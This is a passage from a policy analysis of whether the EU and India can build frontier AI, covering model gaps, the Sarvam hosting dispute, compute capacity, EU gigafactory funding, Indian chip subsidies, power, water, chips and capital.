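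The plan is more feasible than it sounds. Training a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 3,500 H100 chips could complete the run in three months at 33 per cent utilisation, and the Indian government already subsidises chips for companies like Sarvam. The run would use about thirteen times as much compute as the one for Sarvam 105B, so the engineers would meet new problems, such as chips that fail midway and experts within the model that receive too few tokens to learn anything. Sarvam would also need time and chips for reinforcement learning, which greatly improved Large 4's programming.

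If everything went well, India would have a model trained with about as much compute as Mistral's. Its score would depend more on Sarvam's data and methods than on the number of parameters. Mistral had built several generations of large models before Large 4, which still scored less than half as high as Opus 5.5.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Sarvam launched its Indian hosting service, Token Factory, on 16 November. Six of the eight models it offered were Chinese, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*). Many Indians were dismayed because they had thought of Sarvam as India's rival to these Chinese companies.

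Critics objected that the government had supported Sarvam to build Indian models, and that public money was now helping to pay for chips that mostly ran Chinese ones. They also worried about the security of customers' data. In July, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan had justified an Indian hosting service in terms of "token sovereignty", meaning that India should meet more of its own demand for AI on servers inside the country. A Chinese model on an Indian server meets this goal, because the goal concerns where the computing happens.

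Bordoloi defends Sarvam on commercial grounds, arguing that it must survive long enough to build better models and that hosting can pay for the research. American companies such as Together AI run similar services. But Bordoloi goes further than Sarvam would and agrees with the government economists that India should not chase the frontier. He would rather India repeat its success in IT services, which it achieved without reinventing the computer.

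Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a publicly supported company must answer for what it builds, but they blame government policy more than they blame Sarvam. By early October, about 83 per cent of the computing subsidies the government had committed were for developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build products. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 per cent. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think a healthy industry also needs many companies that make applications, security products and data collections.

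Using a hosting company in India does not guarantee that data is secure. Criminal marketplaces have begun to sell prompts and answers taken from hosting companies, reportedly for around $1,000 per terabyte, and some of this material contains passwords or details of banks' networks. India has no mature security standard for these companies. A bank that moves from a server in China to one in India escapes Chinese law, but its data may still be easy to steal.

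Sarvam's catalogue shows only what the company expects customers to want, and sales figures for each model would be better evidence of demand. But Mistral, whose own model is much stronger than Sarvam's, also hosts a competitor's model. Krutrim, an Indian start-up that trained one of the country's first large language models from scratch, has added a cloud business that rents out chips. All three companies seem to have found it easier to meet demand for computing than demand for the best model.

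Hosting may also slow the research it is meant to fund. Chips that are serving Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used at the same time to train Sarvam's next model. If the hosting business grows, managers will have to choose between paying customers and a training run that may fail, and a company short of cash will usually choose the customers. The government could address this by attaching conditions to its support, such as reserving subsidised chips for training.

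### Which gaps come from scale

The table shows the strongest general-purpose model from each of the four main projects. The scores are from the current version of the Intelligence Index.

| Developer | Best model | Date | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Score | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 4 | October 2026 | 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 | probably 7 to 12 months, not directly measured |
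| EUROPA, led by Domyn | none yet | chosen June 2026 | 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ available | none yet | none yet |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | about 7 × 10²³ | no comparable score | not measured |
| BharatGen | Param2 | February 2026 | probably below 10²⁴ | no comparable score | not measured |

Mistral probably trails American developers mostly because of scale. Artificial Analysis found open models furthest behind on scientific research tasks and on a very hard exam, half of which tests knowledge. A model retains more facts when it is larger and trained on more data, and it does better on long scientific tasks after heavy reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training require more computing power than Mistral has.

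Large 4's smaller gap to the best Chinese open models looks more like a result of what Mistral chose to focus on. The model is about level with GLM-5.3 at programming, which accounts for a quarter of the index, but six points behind overall, so it must trail by about eight points on average in the other three-quarters. Mistral spent the last three weeks of training on programming and cyber defence because customers asked for them. It could probably narrow the gap elsewhere by putting similar effort into office work and science.

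Sarvam's and BharatGen's models trail the frontier in general ability almost entirely because they were trained at a smaller scale. Sarvam 105B used perhaps one-eightieth of GPT-5's training compute, and no choice of data could make up for that in programming or mathematics. The models are still useful because of their focus on Indian languages, especially languages and dialects with few recordings. If Sarvam finishes its trillion-parameter model, its developers will have to decide how much of the training data to devote to such languages and how much to the code and science covered by international tests.

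## Compute: chips, data centres and electricity

Mistral, Sarvam and BharatGen trail the American leaders largely because they have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a margin of error of nearly half a million either way. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI has also disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which rose from 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate by that last figure gives about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, which can be used to roughly compare companies that count chips with regions that count gigawatts.

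### One developer and a whole continent

Individual data centres are also growing fast. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest today, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be more than twice as large by January 2028. The table compares them with what Europe and India have or plan. The figures for Europe and Mistral were converted from gigawatts, and the gigafactory figure is based on counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, which is roughly right for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

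| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites | 1.7 million | end of 2025 |
| Colossus 2, one site | 1.5 million | late 2026 |
| Hyperion, one site | 3.7 million | January 2028, planned |
| All AI data centres in Europe | about 2.1 million | end of 2026 |
| Mistral | under 0.2 million | 2026 |
| EuroHPC's supercomputers | about 0.04 million, a rough guess | 2026 |
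| Seven EU gigafactories | about 1.75 million | mid-2028, planned |
| Chips offered through the IndiaAI Mission | under 0.04 million | late 2025 |

Europe already has about as much AI computing power as OpenAI was using a year ago. But hundreds of companies, universities and cloud customers share it, and no European developer has more than a small part.

Foreign companies also own much of the computing in Europe and India. According to Epoch AI, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and some of their machines are in Europe and India. Even when another company runs the site, an American company may control who uses the chips. In October 2025, for example, the British company Nscale agreed to install about 12,600 Nvidia chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal.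 Portugal can regulate the site, but a Portuguese laboratory that wanted to train a model there would have to ask Microsoft.

Mistral has under 200 megawatts of capacity, less than a tenth of Europe's total, and rents some of it to others. For an independent AI power, the capacity that one willing developer can use for years at a time matters more than the total within its borders.

### A forecast for 2031

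The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the Europe 2031 scenario estimates how each region's share of the world's AI computing will change. It counts Britain and Norway as part of Europe, so the familiar figure of 5 per cent for Europe overstates the EU's share. The forecasters expect Norway alone to have 11 per cent of Europe's capacity in 2031.

Europe 2031 starts with the world total, which it assumes will reach 300 gigawatts of AI computing in 2030 and 373 in 2031. This is slower growth than the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expected in April 2025, when it estimated 435 gigawatts by 2030. To check that chipmakers could build enough for its own forecast, Europe 2031 estimates that there will be about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines by 2031. In theory, these could print enough chips for another 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. If half of that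 capacity went to AI chips, it would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast needs.

The forecasters added up the data centres that companies and governments have announced for Europe, which gave 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and just over 17 by 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise from about 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall back to slightly below 5 per cent as other regions built faster. The United States would have around 70 per cent, China 15 and the rest of the world 10.

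The European total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It assumes that companies will complete most of the projects they have announced. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 projects and finds that the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations could lower the total substantially. It also warns that some capacity may be counted twice, because a planned Dutch site might become one of the EU's gigafactories. AI World expects France to have about 2.4 gigawatts in 2031, or 35.3 per cent of the continent's total, which implies a total of under 7 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts a total of 17.5 gigawatts, with 24 per cent of it, or 4.2 gigawatts, in France. If the lower total is right, Europe's share in 2031 will be about 2 per cent.

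The AI Futures Project was even more pessimistic, expecting the United States and China to have practically all of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade. Europe 2031 departed from that forecast because companies are already building in Europe. This seems reasonable, but neither group knows where companies will put their chips in 2030.

### The AI gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. The Commission hopes for roughly €30 billion in investment, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors.

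Most of the public money is not yet certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and that participating states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the next seven-year budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to adopt. If the states contribute only the required minimum, €2 billion is firm and €8 billion is conditional.

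Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted in early 2026, allows two forms of public support. Public funders can pay part of the cost of building the computing equipment, or they can commit to buying access to it once it is running. The Commission chose the second option. The EU can spend up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment on access, and the participating states must spend at least as much as the EU does.

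If the equipment for one site cost €4 billion, the EU could promise to buy up to €680 million of computing time, and the states would promise at least as much. The owners would still have to raise the whole €4 billion first, because the public payments begin only when the machines run. Banks should lend more readily against €1.36 billion of guaranteed sales, but the owners would need to earn the other two-thirds, and their profit, from other customers while their chips lost value. The arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for an unfinished site, but it makes the programme depend on investors who can wait several years for their money.

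Investors have been slow to commit so far. In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids to 3 December after receiving none (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The Commission wants the gigafactories to be operational by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026). A consortium that already has land and a grid connection could meet that date, since gigawatt sites take about two years to build and these are smaller.

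The tender supports Open Future's worry that the gigafactories could end up serving large foreign companies. It lets foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, the big early buyers that make a site profitable. Their services there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Bidders that depend on a few big customers must show how they will find more European ones over time. But if American companies take most of the capacity in the first years, European developers will get the machines only when they are no longer new. Open Future also points out that the programme is a bet on one kind of AI, since smaller and more specialised models would not need sites this large.

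The programme is modest for its stated purpose of training frontier models. The seven gigafactories together would have slightly less than half of Hyperion's planned capacity, and they would open some months later. If the world's AI computing capacity triples every year from about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the gigafactories will have about 0.7 per cent of it in mid-2028. A single developer with all seven would have roughly as much capacity as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but the Commission plans to spread them across countries, consortia and customers.

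A single gigafactory could still transform a company like Mistral, which trained Large 4 in two months on 3,800 chips. With 100,000 similar chips, Mistral could do the same amount of arithmetic in about two and a half days, or repeat the run 26 times in two months to try different designs. The Commission could give one or two developers most of the public computing time, if it were willing to leave the others with little.

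### India's subsidised chips

India's government owns few AI chips. It pays part of the price when start-ups, universities and public bodies rent chips from private companies such as Yotta and Tata Communications. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. By late 2025 these companies had offered about 38,000 chips, and some users paid only about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. In February 2026 the government said it would add another 20,000 chips.

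Officials often measure this support in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour, and the totals sound large. Take a figure of 9.318 million subsidised GPU-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

9,318,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,060 chips running for a year

That is under 3 per cent of the 38,000 chips on offer. The computers OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do at least as much work in five and a half hours. The number of chips in the scheme is therefore a poor guide to how much computing Indian developers get from it.

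However, 9.318 million hours would be a lot of computing time for a single model. If all the chips were H100s running at a third of their peak speed, Sarvam could train about 15 models like Sarvam 105B, or one trillion-parameter model of the kind it has announced. The trillion-parameter model would take about 7.7 million hours, leaving some for experiments. The Mission gave Sarvam access to 4,096 H100s in 2025, so it can concentrate its support on one developer. It can help an Indian developer reach roughly Mistral's scale, but matching even SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would take about 16 times as many chips as the whole scheme had then.

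### India's gigawatt projects

Private companies plan far more. Europe 2031 lists three Indian announcements, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates has announced the same total, 5 gigawatts, with less than a hundredth of India's population. The largest Indian projects differ in who will own them and whom they will serve.

| Project | Owner | Main customers | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
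| Jamnagar, Gujarat | Reliance | Reliance's own services and cloud customers | up to 3 GW |
| Google's AI hub, Visakhapatnam | Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners | Google and its cloud customers | about 1 GW at first |
| HyperVault, several sites | Tata Consultancy Services, with the American investor TPG | OpenAI is the first | 100 MW for OpenAI, which may grow to 1 GW |
| Digital Connexion, Visakhapatnam | Reliance, Brookfield of Canada and Digital Realty of the US | cloud and AI companies | 1 GW by 2030 |

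These are announced plans, and the early stages are much smaller. Reliance planned to open about 120 megawatts at Jamnagar in the second half of 2026. Google has promised $15 billion over five years, which at American prices would pay for about half a gigawatt of fully equipped data centre. Construction is cheaper in India and Google makes its own chips, so the money may buy more capacity there, but the company will probably have to spend more to fill the site.

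OpenAI's Indian capacity will help Indian users get fast and reliable service and give Tata income and experience, but it won't help anyone train an Indian frontier model. To encourage foreign cloud companies to use Indian data centres, the government's February 2026 budget also offered them a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from those centres.

Jamnagar matters most to India's chances of becoming an independent power because an Indian company, Reliance, will own it. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 3 gigawatts would power about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well above what any single developer was using at the end of 2025. But Reliance has no frontier laboratory and may not want one. In October 2025 it began giving millions of its mobile customers free access to Google's Gemini. If Reliance can fill the data centre with paying customers, it would need a strong reason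 to use years of that capacity for its own model.

### What 15 per cent of the world's computing would cost

The price of the Transformative AI Strategy's 15 per cent target for 2030 depends mainly on how large the world total will be. On Europe 2031's forecast of 300 gigawatts, 15 per cent is 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's one-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion including chips. Then:

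0.15 × 300 GW × $32 billion per GW = $1.44 trillion

Monika Schnitzer, who convened the strategy's senior members, expects a similar figure, €1.3 trillion. But 300 gigawatts is a high forecast. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects data centres of every kind to need only 290 gigawatts in 2030.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) gives half as much for AI. It defines AI capacity narrowly, counting only 2.3 gigawatts in the world today, although OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A forecast from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, implies a still lower figure. According to the trade publication Enlit, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 53 gigawatts. That equals about 75 gigawatts of capacity if the centres draw 71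 per cent of their maximum on average.

| Forecast for 2030 | World AI capacity | 15 per cent of it | Cost at $32 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 | 300 GW | 45 GW | $1.4 trillion |
| Structure Research | 150 GW | 22.5 GW | $720 billion |
| IEA, converted from electricity use | about 75 GW | about 11 GW | about $360 billion |

The price per gigawatt looks sound. Another large American site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, including cooling, or $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. If a forecast counts only server power, the cost of Europe's share rises by more than a third, to about $2 trillion under the highest forecast.

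Part of this spending is already planned, since announced projects account for about 17 gigawatts by 2031. On the highest forecast, Europe would still need at least 28 gigawatts more from unannounced projects, at a cost of about $900 billion. On the IEA's forecast, the announced projects would exceed the target if companies finished them by 2030. The same 15 per cent target could therefore require a continent-wide building effort or little more than finishing announced projects on time, depending on the forecast. A target in gigawatts for European developers would be easier to plan for.

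About two-thirds of the cost of a data centre goes to servers and networking equipment, which wear out or become outdated within several years. Whoever pays for Europe's data centres in 2030 will have to replace most of the equipment before 2040.

### Who gets the chips

Money alone may not get a newcomer enough chips. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that should last until at least the end of 2027. Nvidia cannot finish its processors without this memory, however many chips TSMC makes. Suppliers usually serve customers that ordered long in advance, buy regularly and can pay deposits, and a gigafactory consortium that has yet to win its tender meets none of these conditions.

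As long as chipmakers are producing at full capacity, a data centre in Europe means one fewer somewhere else. Europe 2031 assumes that if Europe's share tripled, most of the gain would come from the United States, which would lose about nine percentage points. American cloud companies might accept this if Europe offered them better sites, but they would have little reason to give up chips to European rivals. Washington would also have a say if it required export licences.

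The gigafactories need few enough chips that this should delay them by months at worst. Meeting the 15 per cent target, or building a European or Indian laboratory as large as OpenAI, would take many more. A buyer on that scale would have to place firm orders at least a year or two before its buildings were ready, and risk having chips but no power to run them.

### Grid connections

A data centre can wait longer for electricity than for chips. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimated in February 2026 that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large electricity users were stuck in connection queues worldwide. Many of these projects are speculative, and some developers apply in several places for one data centre, but serious projects must wait behind them unless the grid operator separates them out.

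The 45 gigawatts in the most expensive version of the target would use about 280 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of what the EU consumes today. The share can be higher where data centres are concentrated. In Ireland, they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had by then stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin. Irish regulators have since allowed new connections if the data centre provides generators or batteries to match its demand.

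American developers get around the queues by generating their own power. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the US use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. This is harder to copy in Europe, where gas is expensive. The IEA also calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, so buyers now face long waits for turbines too.

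A better option for Europe is a flexible connection, under which a data centre gets power sooner if it agrees to draw less when the grid is short of capacity. The IEA thinks flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts. Training suits this arrangement fairly well because engineers can pause a run and resume it from a saved copy, whereas a hospital's AI service has to keep running. But AI data centres also strain the grid in a new way, because their load can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second when thousands of chips stop calculating to exchange results. Operators install batteries or similar devices to smooth out these swings, which may explain why Skeleton, an Estonian maker of fast energy storage, is in the Nordic-Baltic bid.

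Europe can also build data centres far from their users. Epoch AI estimates that data travel from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds. A model may need ten seconds to write a long answer, so a data centre in northern Sweden can serve Italy well. Europe 2031 suggests the Nordic countries for their hydropower, France for its nuclear plants, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that still have gigawatt grid connections.

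India's grid is growing much faster than Europe's. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts India's peak demand at about 250 gigawatts in 2024, up 54 per cent since 2017, and forecasts that annual consumption will rise by over 570 terawatt-hours in five years. The 5 gigawatts on Europe 2031's list would use about 31 terawatt-hours, a twentieth of that increase. India can therefore supply enough power nationally, but delivering it to one town around the clock is harder because much of the new electricity comes from solar panels and data centres also run at night. Air conditioning will account for over a fifth of the growth in demand, and it strains the grid on hot days, when data centres need the most power for cooling.

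### The price of power

European industry often pays two to three times as much for electricity as American industry. Many people treat this as a decisive handicap, but chips are so expensive that it matters less for AI than for steel or aluminium. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of an American data centre with one gigawatt of servers, spreading the price of the equipment over its life. The total is $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that the servers run at 71 per cent of their maximum power, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then:

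1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

At the American price, electricity is 7 per cent of the total cost of owning and running the data centre. Doubling that price would raise the total by 7 per cent, and tripling it would raise the total by 14 per cent. A cloud company with thin margins might build elsewhere as a result, but a government that wanted a frontier laboratory for strategic reasons could accept the extra cost.

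If a data centre's chips arrive before its power supply, the owner still bears nearly all of the other costs, about $660 million a month. Waiting a month for power therefore costs more than paying double for electricity for a year. European governments that want AI data centres would probably do better to speed up grid connections than to subsidise power.

Cleaner power may be some consolation for the EU. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects renewables to meet around 70 per cent of EU data centres' electricity needs by 2030, while natural gas supplies about 60 per cent in the United States. A site with a long-term contract for wind or hydropower is less exposed to gas price shocks like those Europe suffered in 2022.

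### Permits and cooling water

Epoch AI found that American developers took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, not counting the time needed to get permits. A European developer may need separate approvals for land use, environmental effects, backup generators and the grid connection, and opponents can challenge several of them in court. Local politics can also stop a project that has its permits. Meta abandoned a very large data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands in 2022 after opposition from residents and the Dutch parliament. Several European think tanks recommend special zones with permits prepared in advance, which would help most in regions that want the data centres.

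Indian states compete for such projects and often assemble the land themselves, so a company with a state government's backing can start quickly. Land disputes and slow courts remain a risk, particularly where farmers lose their fields.

Water use is a common reason for local opposition to data centres. Modern AI chips are packed so tightly that fans cannot cool them, so a liquid carries the heat away through metal plates. The operator then has to release the heat outside, and one way is to evaporate water in a cooling tower. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed a gigawatt of heat entirely this way would use about 36,000 cubic metres of water a day. That is enough for about 270,000 people at 135 litres each a day, India's planning standard for cities.

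The alternative is to chill the liquid with refrigeration and blow air over the coils, which evaporates almost no water but uses more electricity. At least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed systems that do not evaporate water. A developer in dry parts of Spain or Gujarat can do the same at extra cost, or build on the coast and use seawater. A shortage of water can therefore rule out a cheap design at a particular site, but it is unlikely to keep the EU or India from building at all.

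### Whether European or Indian chips could replace Nvidia's

A laboratory that trains frontier models needs tens of thousands of fast chips, each with high-bandwidth memory, that can exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine. It also needs software that lets its engineers use the chips without rewriting all the code they wrote for Nvidia's. Nvidia has spent about two decades developing its own software.

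European companies are starting with easier tasks. SiPearl in France has designed Rhea1, a general-purpose processor for supercomputers that works alongside AI chips but does not replace them. Axelera AI in the Netherlands is developing a chip called Titania with up to €61.6 million from EuroHPC, and VSORA in France has designed one called Jotunn8. Both chips are for inference, which needs less communication between chips than training does. Inference takes about half of OpenAI's computing, so a good European inference chip could free many Nvidia chips for training.

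India is further behind. Its IT minister said in early 2025 that the country would have its own AI processor within three to five years.

Google's experience gives an idea of how long the rest takes. It began using its first AI chip, the TPU, in 2015, for inference only. The second version, in 2017, could also train models. Anthropic did not agree to use up to a million TPUs until October 2025. Google had two advantages that no European or Indian chip company has. Its own enormous demand gave its engineers a customer for every imperfect version, and it could pay for a new design every year or two.

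European chips could therefore take over some inference by about 2028, if their makers can get enough memory and persuade customers to adapt their software. A European chip good enough to train a frontier model is unlikely before the early 2030s, and an Indian one will probably take some years longer. China is the best example of a country that has tried to develop its own chips faster. Its chips now run many Chinese models, but Europe 2031 notes that China has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI computing measured by power and only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. Chinese data centres thus get less than half as much computing from each gigawatt as the world average, which would be a serious drawback in a country where grid connections are scarce.

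Advanced AI chips designed in the EU or India would still have to be made in Taiwan. The plant that TSMC and its European partners are building in Dresden will make chips several generations older than those Nvidia uses, and Tata's plant at Dholera in Gujarat will make older ones still. The Chinese company Huawei designed its own chips and had TSMC make them, but new American export rules forced TSMC to stop supplying it in September 2020.

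## Capital: who could pay, and whether revenue would follow

A European or Indian laboratory that secured chips and electricity would have to pay for them every year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). That is triple what OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about a third more than ASML's annual sales.

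### What a frontier developer spends in a year

Frontier developers spend about half of their budgets or more on computing. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. Epoch AI estimated the budgets of three other developers from press reports and stock-market filings. The table shows each item as a share of operating costs.

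| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 31% | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 18% | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff, marketing, data and everything else | 51% | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Total costs | $34 billion | $9.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

OpenAI's two computing figures are payments to Microsoft, its main supplier. They leave out computing rented from other companies but may include Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI also spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. MiniMax spent 15 per cent of its budget on staff, and Z.ai spent 23 per cent. Developers rarely report what they pay for data, but the amounts can be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

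If computing makes up 50 to 70 per cent of total spending, a company that spends $50 billion on it needs $70 billion to $100 billion a year in all. A smaller entrant with as many chips as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 would spend about $12 billion on computing and perhaps $20 billion overall.

A newcomer might have to pay more for the same chips because it would have no multi-year contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company mainly blamed a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

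### What $50 billion means for the EU and for India

The EU could afford OpenAI's computing bill if its governments agreed to pay it. The same bill would be a heavy burden for India. The table uses exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro and 95 rupees to the dollar.

| $50 billion as a share of | EU | India |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| The central budget | 23% of the EU's own budget | 9% of the central government's budget |
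| Spending by all levels of government | about 0.5% | about 4% |
| Defence spending | about 11% | about 60% |

The EU's own budget is small because national governments do most of the spending, but the Union can also borrow. In 2025 it created a €150 billion fund for loans to member states that buy weapons, which is nearly three and a half times the cost of OpenAI's computing in 2026. To cover that same computing cost, India's government would need about twice what it spends on subsidised food for some 800 million people.

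The spending would have to continue for more than one year. Reuters also reports that OpenAI aims to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030. Spread over five years, that is $120 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of the EU's GDP and 2.9 per cent of India's.

### What investors have put in so far

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The money would pay for about 25 days of OpenAI's computing. Samsung led the round, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the fund at roughly €5 billion, which would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's computing.

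Mistral's valuation has nearly doubled since September 2025, when ASML led a €1.7 billion round. Industrial companies led both of its largest rounds. They may be more patient than venture capital funds, which have to sell their shares within about ten years. But Samsung also makes memory for AI chips and may care more about winning a customer than about European independence.

Sarvam is raising up to $300 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The full amount would pay for just over two days of OpenAI's computing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that Sarvam had secured $234 million by June, with the Indian IT company HCLTech as lead investor.

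India's government is likely to receive 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised chips. Sarvam gave it compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later turn into shares, so taxpayers would share in any success. At the current valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, which gives a rough idea of how small the subsidy has been.

In November Anthropic went public, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $79 billion before fees, about 23 times as much as Mistral's round.

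National totals are just as lopsided. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the government and largest companies spend. The previous edition put total investment from 2013 to 2024 at about $471 billion in the United States, $13 billion in Germany and $11 billion each in France and India. French AI companies raised about as much in those twelve years as American ones did in an average two weeks of 2025.

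### Why Europe's savings go elsewhere

Europe has enough savings to pay for frontier AI, but very little of this money goes into risky young companies. EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion for American households, according to Mario Draghi's report *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). OpenAI's computing plan for 2026 would cost about 3 per cent of the EU total.

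One reason is that in most EU countries the state pays pensions directly out of today's workers' contributions, so there is no large fund to invest. Draghi puts pension assets at 32 per cent of GDP in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden hold 62 per cent of the EU total.

Insurers have large sums to invest, but EU rules make shares in young companies expensive for them. Under the standard formula, an insurer that buys €100 of unlisted shares must set aside about €49 of its own capital against losses, before any allowance for diversification. The figure is €22 for shares it commits to hold for the long term. The formula requires nothing against the risk of default on euro-area government bonds, so while the rules protect policyholders, they also steer policyholders' savings towards governments.

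European households keep much of the rest in bank deposits, and banks need borrowers with steady income or something to repossess. A failed training run leaves nothing to sell. But banks will lend against chips, and in March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris. Mistral can therefore borrow from banks more easily for its hosting business than for its research.

Investors who back companies across the EU also have to deal with 27 sets of insolvency, tax and company law. This keeps investment funds too small to put €500 million into one company, so the most successful start-ups turn to American investors and often move their headquarters or list their shares in New York.

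Europe also has few technology companies rich enough to buy or support an AI laboratory. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic. These companies also supplied computing and sold the laboratories' models to their cloud customers. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral, but it has no cloud business. ASML's entire 2025 profit, a little under €10 billion, would pay for less than three months of OpenAI's computing.

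### Why India's money goes into data centres

India has less to save, since its GDP per head is under $3,000 a year. Families put much of their savings into gold, property and bank deposits. The main pension fund for private-sector workers buys mostly bonds, and shares only through index funds, so none of its money reaches a company like Sarvam. Several of Sarvam's backers are American venture funds or their offshoots.

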